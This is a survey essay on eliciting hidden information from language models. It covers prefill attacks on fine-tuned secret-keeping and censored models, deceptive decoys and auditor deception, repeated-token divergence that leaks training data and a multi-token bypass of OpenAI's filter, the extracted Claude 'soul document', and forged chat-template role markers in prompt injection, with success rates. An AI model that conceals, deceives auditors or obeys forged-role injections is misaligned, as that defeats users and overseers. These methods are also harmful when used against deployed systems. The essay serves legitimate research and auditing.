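In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information but deny having it.

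The first kind treats every user as a woman or, in a second version, as a man. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from 2024, which means they continued its training on a narrow set of examples. In 500 of these, users asked questions about themselves and the answers suited one gender. For a question about daily iron intake, the "female" version learned to recommend 18 mg and the "male" version 8 mg. No example stated the user's gender, so the model had to infer it from the pattern. In another 150 examples, users asked about their own gender and the assistant said it could not tell.

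To check that the models had learned the fact, the researchers gave them 400 questions with two options, one right for a woman and the other for a man. The fine-tuned models did about as well as the original model did when it was told the gender at the start of the question.

The second kind of model receives an ordinary question along with an instruction written in Base64, a standard code that turns any text into a string of letters and digits. One such instruction asks for the answer in the form of a telegram. Llama 3.3 70B learned to follow these instructions from about 43,000 examples, and learned never to say what they meant from 5,000. The third kind plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about one secret word (gold, moon or flag, depending on the version) but refuses to say it. Its training examples contain hints about the word but never the word itself.

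A second, smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. The researchers chose a smaller model because people who oversee the most capable models may have to rely on weaker ones. They told the auditor what sort of secret to look for. In the main comparison, they asked the secret-keeping model questions meant to get the fact out directly, for example by pretending that the game was over or that a developer was running a test. The auditor read one question and one reply. With most methods, it also saw extra evidence, such as what the secret-keeping model wrote after a prefill.

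| What the auditor saw | User's gender (accuracy, %) | Encoded instruction (similarity, 0–100) | Secret word (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and ordinary reply | 50.5 | 13.4 | 1.1 |
| Plus a reply after many examples of an assistant giving away secrets | 56.1 | 18.0 | 1.5 |
| Plus the best reading of the model's internal state | 87.0 | 52.2 | 4.1 |
| Plus a prefilled reply | 95.5 | 95.9 | 4.3 |
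| Plus a prefilled user message | 97.7 | 96.8 | 7.2 |

With only the ordinary reply, the auditor did no better than chance on gender, because a refusal contains no clues. With the prefilled reply, its accuracy rose to 95.5%. Several tools were used to read the model's internal state, and the table gives the best one for each secret. The best tool on gender looked for features inside the network and gave the auditor descriptions of them. It came within nine percentage points of the prefill, but it needs full access to the model's weights, while a prefill needs only an interface that accepts one.

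In the last row, the assistant has just declined, and the model has to continue the *user's* next message, which begins to give the answer. This worked slightly better than the prefilled reply on all three secrets. The idea is that the training examples taught the model to keep secrets as the assistant, so it may not do so when it writes as somebody else.

### What the three figures count

Cywiński and colleagues tried ten prefills on each kind of model, using a separate validation set, and used the best one in the main test. The validation results vary greatly between the secrets, partly because they measure different things.

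| Secret | Range over ten prefills | What counts as success | Result with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's gender | 44.6–88.0% | One guess between two options is right | 50% |
| Encoded instruction | 98–100 | Similarity in meaning of the best of five guesses, as judged by GPT-4 | No fixed level |
| Secret word | 0% for all ten | One guess at any word is right | Close to 0% |

A result of 50% on gender doesn't mean that a prefill worked half the time. It may not have worked at all. Suppose a prefill gives the auditor the right answer in a share $q$ of cases and nothing useful in the rest, where the auditor guesses. Its accuracy is then

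$$A = q + \frac{1 - q}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 2A - 1$$

On this assumption, an accuracy of 63% means that the prefill revealed the gender in 26% of cases, and 88% means that it did so in 76%. Eight of the ten prefills scored 63% or less. Four of those were within about three and a half points of 50%, and two more scored no more than a little above 58%, so most of the eight gave the auditor little information. The 95.5% in the main test came from one prefill, which the researchers had picked as the best of ten.

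The best of the ten openings presented the gender as something the model had concluded. The worst, which scored 44.6%, presented it as what the model's analysis showed. These are nearly the same, so it's hard to see why one did better. An attacker who doesn't know the answer can't choose between such openings by checking which one gets it right.

The encoded instruction was the easiest secret to get, although it looks like the most complete success. The text was already in the prompt, and Cywiński and colleagues note that the original Llama model could decode some Base64 before they trained it. Once a reply starts by saying that it will decode the instruction, the decoded text is by far the most likely continuation. A person could also decode the string with any Base64 decoder, without using the model. The researchers had to choose an auditor that couldn't read Base64, because otherwise it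 would have decoded the instruction without help. The prefill removed a refusal here, and all ten prefills did so about equally well.

The secret word is the opposite case. After a prefill, the model rarely refused, but it also rarely gave the right word and often gave a wrong one, such as "secret". Cywiński and colleagues suggest that training had made the English word itself very improbable, separately from any tendency to refuse. In the toy example, this would mean that the prefill set the first factor to 1 but the probability of "Brandt" stayed close to 0.

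The researchers tested this explanation by asking for the word in 20 other languages, because the training had not suppressed the foreign words. Without a prefill, the model still refused. Combining the foreign-language request with the prefill raised the success rate sharply. So the model had two separate obstacles to disclosure, the refusal and the suppression of the word itself, and the prefill removed the refusal. This is also the best support in the study for the view that refusals happen mostly at the start of a reply, because the prefill stopped the refusal even when the word stayed hidden.

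The gender model didn't have this second obstacle. Its training answers freely used words like "women" and "men", so the words that reveal the secret were ordinary vocabulary for it. That probably explains why a good prefill could work on this model but not with the secret word, though it doesn't explain why results varied among the ten prefills.

The prefill's low scores on the secret word don't mean that the word was well protected, either. The model was supposed to give clues, and when the researchers asked for a hint, the auditor guessed the word from the reply 42% of the time, about ten times as often as with the prefill.

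### Facts that a developer trained a model to withhold

All three secrets were artificial, and the researchers had added each in a single round of fine-tuning. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for concealment that researchers had not built into the models. They used open-weight models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. They sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge.

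The main tests used two models from the Qwen3 family. Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions, picked 100 that one of the models tended to answer badly, and kept 90 of them for the final test. They then used GPT-4.1-mini, a model without this censorship, to collect over 1,500 facts that good answers might contain, and a second model checked those facts. For each method, they generated ten replies per question, and another model judged which facts each reply mentioned or contradicted.

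Their prefill restated the question as the opening of an answer. It reduced refusals on both models and brought out more true facts. On the smaller model, it was also the only method that raised the share of replies containing a falsehood. Refusals contain no factual claims, so replacing them with answers can increase both true and false ones. Someone who didn't know the history would have received more facts and more errors, with nothing to distinguish them.

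The researchers got better results by dropping the chat template and giving the model a plain document to continue. The document contained the question, a censored reply, and the beginning of a reply from an unbiased system. Because this format has no assistant turn, what the model learned about how the assistant should behave may apply less. The method also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, on which the researchers didn't try the ordinary prefill.

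Prefilling the user's message failed, although it had been the best method on the artificial secrets. One Qwen3 model tended to end the user's message almost immediately. The other finished the message and then wrote an assistant's reply, which was nearly always censored. This behavior is enough to explain the failure, but the difference in training may also have contributed. Perhaps the artificial secrets were tied closely to the assistant's role because a few hundred examples had taught the model to keep them in exactly that role, while real censorship training may have affected the model more broadly.

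None of the methods Casademunt and colleagues tried, including further training for honesty, eliminated all the false answers. Their results show that a prefill can weaken concealment that a developer built into a model for its own purposes. The size of this effect is less certain, because they chose questions that produced a mixture of true and false replies. They did so because they expected that questions the models always refused would favour methods aimed at refusals.

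### A secret in the system message

The hidden facts in the experiments so far were mostly in the model's parameters, but an operator's secret is normally in the system message. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) studied this situation using models with a hidden task. In one case, the system message told a tutor model to get the user's e-mail address without asking for it directly. In another, a travel assistant had to book flights on one airline even though they cost more. The system message also ordered the model to keep this objective strictly confidential.

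After the model had finished its work, the researchers questioned it, comparing two ways of starting its answer with an admission. They first asked a multiple-choice question about whether the model had a secret objective, then asked it to complete a sentence stating the objective.

With a *prefilled turn*, the researchers wrote an admission as the model's answer to the first question, and the model then answered the second question in its own words. With a *prefilled reply*, they wrote the admission and the start of the sentence about the objective in a single assistant message, which the model had to continue. The wording was almost the same in both cases, but the unfinished sentence was part of the user's request in the first and part of the assistant's reply in the second.

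In the formula, a prefilled turn only changes $x$. The new reply still starts from $P(y_1 \mid x)$, where the model can refuse or deny everything, while a prefilled reply skips that step.

Li, Phuong and Tan divided each hidden objective into three details, such as the airline's name, and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. On Claude Sonnet 4, which they had not fine-tuned, questions alone recovered up to 40% of a task's details, the prefilled turn recovered up to 71%, and the prefilled reply recovered all of them on all four tasks.

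On OpenAI's GPT-4.1, neither questions alone nor the prefilled turn recovered anything. OpenAI's interface doesn't accept prefilled replies, so the effect of one is unknown. The researchers point out that Claude was already more inclined to admit what it was hiding, and that its 100% result may not carry over to other models. In the toy example, Claude would be a shop assistant who names the supplier fairly often without any help. For GPT-4.1, the experiment gives no value for the second factor.

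They then added a decoy, a harmless second objective that the model could mention if it let slip that it had a hidden one. Recovery of the true details with the prefilled reply fell by 40–48% on three of the four tasks. Claude mentioned the decoy in at least 94% of the interrogations. It often finished the prefilled sentence with the decoy, added invented details, and then gave the true objective in the last answer after saying that it should be honest.

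The decoy shows a weakness of prefilling that isn't apparent from the first results. Any plausible objective can complete a sentence that begins "my secret objective is". Li, Phuong and Tan could tell the decoy from the real objective because they knew the right answer. An outsider couldn't, and the usual precaution of asking several times and trusting the details that recur would favour a decoy that appears nearly every time. Consistent inventions can also mislead someone who uses repeat requests, but a prefill may make the problem worse because it rules out the answer that there is nothing to tell.

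### When the model has orders to mislead

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) went beyond decoys, which only give the model something else to say, and instructed the gender model and the encoded-instruction model to deceive their auditors. Audits based on prefills then produced wrong guesses, and in most cases the auditor was about as confident in them as it had been in the correct ones.

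They also tested whether an auditor who didn't know the answer could find a good prefill by trying many and keeping those that made the model most confident. This worked well on the original models but failed on the deceptive ones, because their more confident answers were no longer more likely to be correct.

In some respects, the test was harsher than real audits are likely to be. An automated search wrote the deceptive instructions and could test them on the auditor repeatedly, while a real model would probably have to deceive the auditor on its first try. The auditor also based each guess on a single exchange. Daniels and colleagues expect an audit with many questions and several methods to have a better chance of catching contradictions.

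An operator's system message could easily contain a cover story, such as an instruction to say that the assistant has no special rules, even though it doesn't usually contain a strategy for lying to auditors. A prefill would then sometimes bring out the cover story, and the reply would look like a successful extraction.

### How far the rates carry over

The same prefill method can work well on one model and badly on another that hides the same thing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russian interests. They taught the behaviours through either example conversations or invented documents about the model. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess under attacks that included prefills, and confessions became much rarer.

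An investigating agent, run on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten predictions about what the model was hiding. At least one prediction was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only use ordinary chat, and in about 35% when it could also write prefills.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often made the model start with words it would probably have used anyway, which is the case in the toy example where the first factor is already close to 1. When a separate model wrote a varied set of prefills and ran them all, success rose to 51.6%. Most of the gain came on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On models that had learned it from conversations and then had the stronger of the two kinds of training against confession, no tool they tried improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

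These figures depend heavily on how the models were trained, which limits how far they apply to products. Cywiński and colleagues gave their models between 150 and 5,000 examples of keeping one particular secret. A model behind a shop's chat window has had no training on that shop's system message, only general training in following instructions and perhaps one sentence asking it to be discreet. This could make its secrets easier to extract than the ones in the experiments. But commercial models also get far more training of other kinds than Gemma 2 9B did, which could make their secrets harder to extract.

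The form of the secret also matters. A system message is in the model's input, where the model can copy it, so it has more in common with the encoded instruction and the hidden objectives than with the secret word. But extracting it may require the model to produce several hundred tokens in the right order, while revealing the user's gender requires only one of two words. Li, Phuong and Tan came closest to that situation, but they checked only whether three facts came up, in any wording. None of these experiments measured how often a prefill recovers the complete system message of a deployed product, so neither Claude's 100% nor the secret word's 4% estimates that rate.

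## Text from training that looks like a system message

An attempt to extract a system message can also produce text that was never in the model's input. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 presented a long document as part of its system message, but the document turned out to come from training. Researchers have measured an older attack in much more detail. It makes a model repeat one word until the model departs from the task and sometimes prints memorised text.

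### One word, repeated

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) studies how much training text a model reveals to someone who has never seen the training data. It counts a string $x$ from the training data as extractable if such a person could write a prompt $p$ with $\mathrm{Gen}(p) = x$, where Gen is the model's procedure for producing text.

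The researchers first had models without chat training continue random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. Between 0.03% and 1.4% of the output tokens belonged to memorised passages, depending on the model. With the same method, the figure was only 0.02% for gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. It was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a closely related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. So either the chat model had memorised very little, or this method failed to extract what it had memorised.

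The researchers then told gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat a single word forever. It typically wrote the word several hundred times and then switched to other text, which they call divergence. Most of the new text was nonsense, but some reproduced web pages, novels, code or people's contact details word for word. The amount depended heavily on the repeated word. "Company" produced over 164 times as much training text as "know".

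They recovered over 10,000 different memorised strings for $200 in API fees. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), gives 27,171 for the same amount. The longest string had over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service.

OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers compared the replies with nine terabytes of web text from four public collections. They required an exact match of at least 50 tokens. News articles written after one of these collections shared at most 25 tokens in a row with it, apart from quotations, and the researchers doubled that figure to be safe. The method misses many matches. When the researchers searched Google by hand for text from 494 replies, they found 150 on the web, while the nine terabytes contained only 70.

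They also investigated which stage of training the text came from. They took the 1,000 longest strings, removed the last 50 tokens of each and asked both models to complete them. The chat model completed only 3.5% correctly, although it had produced all of them before, while the instruct model completed 75%. OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, so the strings most likely came from the earlier training that both shared.

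Other models also diverged, but rarely into memorised text. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 replies, and Nasr and colleagues traced the training text in them to just 23 documents. All 12 open models they tested diverged too, but LLaMA 65B, for example, produced memorised text in less than 0.14% of cases. The attack did not work on GPT-4. *Retracing the Past* (2025) links leaks to runs of several tokens where the model is very uncertain about each next token, but memorised text doesn't always follow such a run.

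### OpenAI's filter and Dropbox's two-token phrases

Nasr and colleagues discovered the attack on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. Around the time of publication, OpenAI began to reject prompts that repeated a single token many times. 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* that ChatGPT also flagged requests to repeat a word forever.

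Breitenbach and Wood (2024), two engineers at Dropbox, found in *Bye Bye Bye* that the filter did not catch phrases of more than one token. In January 2024, they sent GPT-3.5 a two-token string repeated 2,048 times. The string contained the name of jq, a program for processing JSON, and the reply closely followed jq's documentation. They then sent GPT-4 a two-token phrase containing the word "maiden", repeated 12,000 times, and got twelve verses of Genesis, close to a 2016 edition of the English Standard Version. The Genesis passage did not appear every time.

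The four matching sentences from the jq documentation share 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens with the original. None would pass the 50-token test, but two are longer than any accidental overlap that Nasr and colleagues found, so the model had probably memorised the text. It is less clear that divergence caused the replies, because both were related to the repeated phrase. One described jq, and the other told how Abraham's servant met Rebekah, a young unmarried woman, at a well. The phrases may simply have led the models to well-known texts.

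These results also seem to conflict with Nasr and colleagues' finding that words of more than one token never caused divergence. In their tests on the instruct model, the probability of continuing to repeat a one-token word fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions, but for words of two or three tokens it stayed above 99% after several thousand. However, Nasr and colleagues asked the model to write the repetitions, while Breitenbach and Wood put them in the prompt and did not ask for more. When they did ask GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever, it wrote over 10,700 tokens of repetitions within ten minutes and was still going, which is consistent with the earlier finding.

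Dropbox reported its results to OpenAI on 24 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that the replies contained training data, and by 29 January its filter also rejected repeated phrases of several tokens.

### Why a long run of one token goes wrong

During training, developers often join many documents into one sequence and put a special token between them. The model learns to ignore whatever came before that token. Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long repetition has a similar effect. Working mainly with LLaMA-2, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues found a mechanism that fits this idea (*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, 2025).

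Many language models give the first token of a sequence far more attention than its content warrants. Researchers call this an attention sink, and it seems to help the model write fluently. To create one, the network has to detect the first token. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and the attention heads in LLaMA-2's first layer give more weight to other tokens than to the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so the layer's output for it differs from its output for any ordinary token. A few neurons in an early layer respond to this difference by adding very large values to the token's representation, and these values attract attention in later layers.

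Repetition confuses the step that recognises the first token. Suppose $k$ tokens come before the repeated one. An attention head gives each of them a score $s_i$ and takes from each a vector $v_i$. Every copy of the repeated token has the same vector $v$ and, for simplicity, the same score $s$. After $n$ copies, the head's output for the latest copy is a weighted average:

$$o_n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s_i} v_i + n\, e^{s} v}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s_i} + n\, e^{s}}$$

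As $n$ grows, the head's output approaches $v$, which is what it would produce if the token were alone at the start of a sequence. If 20 other tokens come first, each with ten times the weight of a copy, their combined share of the average is $200/(200+n)$, which is 80% after 50 copies, 17% after 1,000 and 2% after 10,000. Yona and colleagues prove more generally that the last copy's representation after the whole network converges to that of the token by itself.

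When a token is repeated enough times, the later copies activate the neurons that normally respond to the first token, and the model directs much of its attention to those copies. This took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama 3. When the researchers switched the neurons off, the abnormally large values shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones, which is good evidence that the neurons cause those values.

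The formula may also explain why phrases of several tokens are more stable, because an average of different vectors doesn't match any one token on its own. However, Yona and colleagues found some pairs of different tokens that activate the same neurons without any repetition, because one attention head handles both. A filter that looks for repeats would miss these pairs, but the researchers did not measure how often the pairs elicit training text.

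The mechanism does much more to explain why the model departs from the task than what it writes next. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how attention sinks lead to leaks of training data. In their main example, 50 repetitions of "as" made Pythia-12B describe 3D printing in much the same way as a website in its training data, but in different words. Most short descriptions of 3D printing would mention a digital model and cutting it into layers, so the resemblance is weak evidence of memorisation.

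### A repair inside the network

Yona and colleagues also propose a small change to the model itself. It copies the responsible neuron's value at the second token to every later position, both in the prompt and in the text the model generates. This preserves the attention sink at the first token and prevents later tokens from becoming sinks, assuming that the second token is ordinary.

In their example, the patched model kept repeating the word as requested. They also ran three patched models on five standard benchmarks and called the changes in score negligible. The largest was a 1.83-point drop for LLaMA-1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. LLaMA-2's scores hardly changed, but Mistral's fell on all five benchmarks, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. These drops are small, but their consistency makes them less likely to be noise.

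Only someone who controls the network can make this change, and the neurons have to be identified separately for each model. The change also doesn't remove any memorised text.

### Whether repetition releases a system message

A "repeated-phrase leak" can mean either that a model copies a phrase from its input and continues with the text that follows it there, or that it repeats one phrase many times and then produces other text. Requests to repeat text show that copying can reveal a system message. But nobody appears to have shown that a model prints its system message after diverging from a repeated word.

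The main experiments by Nasr and colleagues would have missed a private system message even if the model had printed one, because they looked for strings that also appear on the web. A developer could test directly whether the attack extracts system messages by putting a random string in one, running the attack many times and searching the replies for the string.

Such a test may reveal little, because the system message comes before the repeated tokens and its influence on them shrinks as they accumulate. Breitenbach and Wood describe an experiment in which 16,000 copies of "dog" between two questions made GPT-3.5 ignore the first question. In another, they placed 3,500 copies of a word in a question-answering template and then asked what context the template had provided. GPT-3.5 replied with an invented passage about the health of dogs.

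Those results concern particular models and prompts, and the effect could also help the attacker. A model that ignores an order to keep its instructions secret might be more likely to copy them, if it can still use the text. *llm-security*, Dropbox's notes on its 2023 experiments, labels one GPT-4 reply to repeated tokens "potential prompt leakage", but confirming that would require comparing the reply with the prompt.

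The name *RepeatLeakage* can cause confusion with divergence. In that paper, Peng, Zhang and colleagues target system prompts, and *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes their method as exploiting repetition. The *RepeatLeakage* title calls the language model "a good repeater", which suggests successful copying, whereas divergence happens when a model stops repeating what the user asked it to repeat.

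### The document from Claude Opus 4.5

*Claude 4.5 Opus’ Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Richard Weiss's account of trying to extract Claude Opus 4.5's system message on the day Anthropic released the model. Weiss was used to recent Claude models inventing sections at the beginning of their system messages, but several replies included a section called "soul_overview" that seemed too specific to be invented. He regenerated one reply ten times and saw only one difference, a missing remark in brackets.

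Weiss eventually recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens. It describes Anthropic's aims and the values it wants Claude to have, and tells Claude to be sceptical of permissions claimed in automated messages. Willison waited for confirmation before reporting the find. He reported it on 2 December, after Amanda Askell of Anthropic wrote that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning (training on example texts). She added that the extracted versions were mostly faithful but not always completely accurate. She also explained that people at Anthropic had been calling it the "soul doc" and that Claude had picked up the name, as Tangermann reports in *Anthropic's "Soul Overview" for Claude Has Leaked*.

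On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a longer document as Claude's constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that this document is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5. The published prompt is therefore roughly 3,500 tokens long, a quarter of the length of the document Weiss recovered, so it cannot have contained that document. Anthropic could have added unpublished text to the prompt, as it does when a developer gives Claude tools, but Askell's statement makes that explanation unnecessary.

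Comparing the extraction with the constitution can't show how accurate the extraction is. Askell had said that Anthropic was still revising the document, and even a perfect copy of a 14,000-token version could match at most 40% of a 35,000-token text. Outsiders therefore have only Askell's statement that the extractions are mostly faithful, without a figure for how faithful they are.

*Claude's new constitution* says that Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training and has Claude write further training data from it, some of it meant to help Claude learn the document. If Anthropic treated the earlier version in the same way, the model was trained on the same material many times and in many forms, which suggests how it could learn such a long text. This training could also produce errors, since a model may blend texts it has learned. Nasr and colleagues, for example, found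 replies that mixed the wording of two software licences.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) shows more directly that models can reproduce text from training done after the initial stage. It compared what two open models wrote with the public data their developers had used in that later training. Many of the passages were exact or very close copies.

The most likely reason the model presented the document as part of its system message is that Weiss had asked for text telling Claude who it is and how to behave, and the model had learned a document that does that. The model predicted the heading and the claim about where the text came from just as it predicted the rest of the reply, so they don't show that the text was in its context.

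### What ten matching replies prove

Weiss took the agreement between his ten replies as a reason to look further. An invented example shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose a model has no stored text and makes up a passage of instructions. There are 20 places where the wording could go one of two ways, and at each place the model independently chooses the likelier wording 80% of the time. The probability that ten replies agree at one place is

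$$0.8^{10} + 0.2^{10} \approx 0.107$$

The probability that ten replies match by chance at all 20 places is $0.107^{20}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. If a model with a stored text would give ten matching replies half the time, a match is about $10^{19}$ times as likely with a stored text as without one, so chance is no longer a serious explanation.

The result depends on the choices being independent. In real text, one choice often determines later ones. A passage that opens with a list of rules continues differently from one that opens with a description of the assistant. If the first choice in the example settled the other 19, ten invented replies would match about 11% of the time.

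Temperature can weaken the evidence as well. It is a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. If the model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ the software uses

$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2. At 0.2, they become about 0.999 and 0.001.

| How the model makes up the passage | Chance that ten replies match |
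|---|---|
| 20 independent choices, temperature 1 | 0.00000000000000000004 |
| The first choice settles the rest, temperature 1 | 0.11 |
| 20 independent choices, temperature 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Always the likelier wording (temperature 0) | 1 |

In the last case, the other nine replies add no information because they can be predicted from the first. The software may still draw each reply separately, but from the same narrow distribution. Drawing more replies doesn't help an investigator find out whether that distribution is narrow because of a stored text or for some other reason.

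Similar prompts cause the same problem. A user who finds an interesting heading in one reply and puts it into the next ten requests has made the first choice for all ten. In the second row of the table, those ten replies would then always match. Regenerating a reply also keeps all the earlier text, including anything that made a particular invention likely. Fresh conversations with differently worded requests are a better test, though they still share the model's parameters.

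Weiss's evidence was still fairly strong, because a model can't easily make up a long, specific text and repeat it nearly word for word at an ordinary temperature. But a model that has learned a sentence wrongly may repeat the mistake in all ten replies.

A lack of agreement between outputs also proves little. Over 93% of the memorised strings that Nasr and colleagues recovered appeared only once. Trusting only strings that recur would have meant rejecting nearly all of them, even though exact matches on the web showed that the model had not made them up.

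### Telling context from training

Even perfect agreement leaves open where a stored text was. Let $D$ stand for ten matching replies, $C$ for the possibility that the text was in the context, and $T$ for the possibility that the model had learned it in training. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(T \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid T)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(T)}$$

A model can give matching replies because it reliably copies its context or because it has memorised a document from training. If ten matching replies are equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who thought the context was twice as likely as training to be the source should still think so after seeing the replies, and a thousand more like them would not change that.

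An observation helps show whether the text came from the context or from training only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. The current date points to the context, as it did in Willison's test of GPT-5. Changing the context is more informative. If a developer calls the model through an API without a system message and the same text comes out, the operator's system message cannot be the source, although hidden text from the vendor still could be. Nasr and colleagues instead kept the training largely the same and changed the conversation by testing a related model. This instruct model had not seen the chat model's earlier conversations, but it still completed strings that the chat model had produced.

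How an operator can stop a leak depends on whether the text came from the system message or from training. The operator can delete a sentence from the system message before the next request, but memorised text stays in the model's parameters, and a filter that compares replies with the system message won't detect it.

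## Forged role markers in the chat template

Someone who types into a chat box or writes a web page that an agent reads controls the content of a message but not the role markers around it. An attacker can get around this limit by forging role markers, writing text that imitates the end of one message and the start of another so that the model mistakes what follows for someone else's words or its own earlier reply.

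*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) compares forged markers to SQL injection, a long-standing attack on databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by pasting the name a visitor types between two quotation marks in a database command. If a visitor types a name, a quotation mark and a command of their own, the quotation mark ends the name early, and the database runs the visitor's command along with the shop's.

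In this schematic example, an agent has fetched a web page with a weather report:

| Piece of the sequence | Who put it there | What the model may take it for |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a tool message | The template | Start of the tool's result |
| A weather report | The page's author | The tool's result |
| Imitation of the marker that ends a message | The page's author | End of the tool's result |
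| Imitation of the marker that opens a user message | The page's author | Start of a new user message |
| An instruction | The page's author | The user's own request |
| Marker that ends a message | The template | End of the user's message |
| Marker that opens an assistant message | The template | The model's turn to reply |

A language model learns only from examples what a boundary between messages looks like, so text that resembles a boundary may work as one. This differs from SQL injection, which a website can stop by escaping quotation marks because the database follows an exact grammar.

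An attacker who forges a role marker can write in a role they don't have, which can help them extract the system message. Someone who writes a page the model reads can forge a user message asking the model to repeat its system message, and a user can forge a system message that appears to withdraw the operator's secrecy instruction. But most experiments on forged markers measure whether a model obeys a planted instruction, such as one to call a tool the attacker named, so their success rates are only indirect evidence of how easily attackers can extract system messages.

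### An imitation of a prefill

*ChatBug* (2024) described an early version of the attack, aimed at getting models to give harmful answers. The user ends a message with the marker for the assistant's role and the first words of the desired reply, and the model continues from there. According to the paper, this works because the model has to follow the template's format but the user doesn't. An attacker needs to know the format, which developers often publish.

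Forged role markers resemble a prefill but don't require access to the API's prefill feature. If the software builds the sequence in the usual way, it still adds a real end marker and then a real assistant header after the user's text, which a true prefill leaves off. The forged words then stand in the sequence as an earlier reply, and the model begins a new one.

Li, Phuong and Tan's prefilled turns were arranged the same way, and on Claude Sonnet 4 they extracted fewer hidden details than prefilled replies did. A forged assistant turn can do no better than a prefilled turn, and the model may also detect the forgery.

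An attacker can forge several kinds of assistant text. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injections (instructions planted in text that a model reads), lists words of agreement, a finished answer and a block of reasoning. Zhan, Song and colleagues tested forged agreement in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) and found that another forgery worked better. Their standard forgery closed a tool's result, gave the attacker's instruction in a forged system message and reopened a user message. It succeeded in 84.8% of cases on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. A version that ended with the assistant starting to agree succeeded in 91.4%. A third version, in which the forged assistant message only reported that a tool had worked and a forged user message then gave the instruction, succeeded in 94.1%.

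### ChatInject

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much forged chat-template markers add to an ordinary injection. The ordinary version was a plain-text message with an attention-grabbing sentence followed by the attacker's instruction. The ChatInject version used the same wording but put the first sentence inside forged system markers and the instruction inside forged user markers.

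They used two benchmarks. InjecAgent gives a model one tool result with an instruction hidden in it. AgentDojo runs whole tasks in simulated services, such as a bank or a travel agency, and checks at the end whether the attacker achieved their goal.

| Model | InjecAgent: plain text | InjecAgent: forged markers | AgentDojo: plain text | AgentDojo: forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
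| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Average | 15.1% | 45.9% | 5.2% | 32.1% |

Forged markers made attacks more successful on every model, though hardly at all on Grok-2 in InjecAgent. Grok-2's template has only weak separators between roles, and Chang and colleagues suggest that imitating them therefore gives the injected text little authority. Llama 4 completed only 22.8% of the users' tasks on AgentDojo when nobody was attacking it, so its low attack success rate there may partly reflect failed attempts at the attacker's tasks rather than resistance.

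A single tool result can also hold an entire forged conversation. Chang and colleagues wrote seven-turn dialogues in which a user and an assistant gradually agree that the attacker's task is necessary. With forged markers around each turn, these dialogues succeeded in 52.3% of InjecAgent cases on average. They also tested the single instruction with either a forged block of reasoning that agreed to it or a forged tool call. Adding the reasoning raised success on GLM-4.5 in InjecAgent from 57.3% to 69.3% but lowered it on gpt-oss in AgentDojo from 51.4% to 48.6%.

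The researchers attacked closed models, whose templates are secret, using templates from open ones. In AgentDojo, the gpt-oss template raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and the Grok-2 template raised it on Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, most borrowed templates did worse than plain text. All these models are at least a year old.

Chang and colleagues accessed the models through hosted services, whose operators decide how text is turned into tokens. Callers can't see the result, so a forged marker in these tests could have reached the model as a real special token or as ordinary characters.

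### The same characters as different tokens

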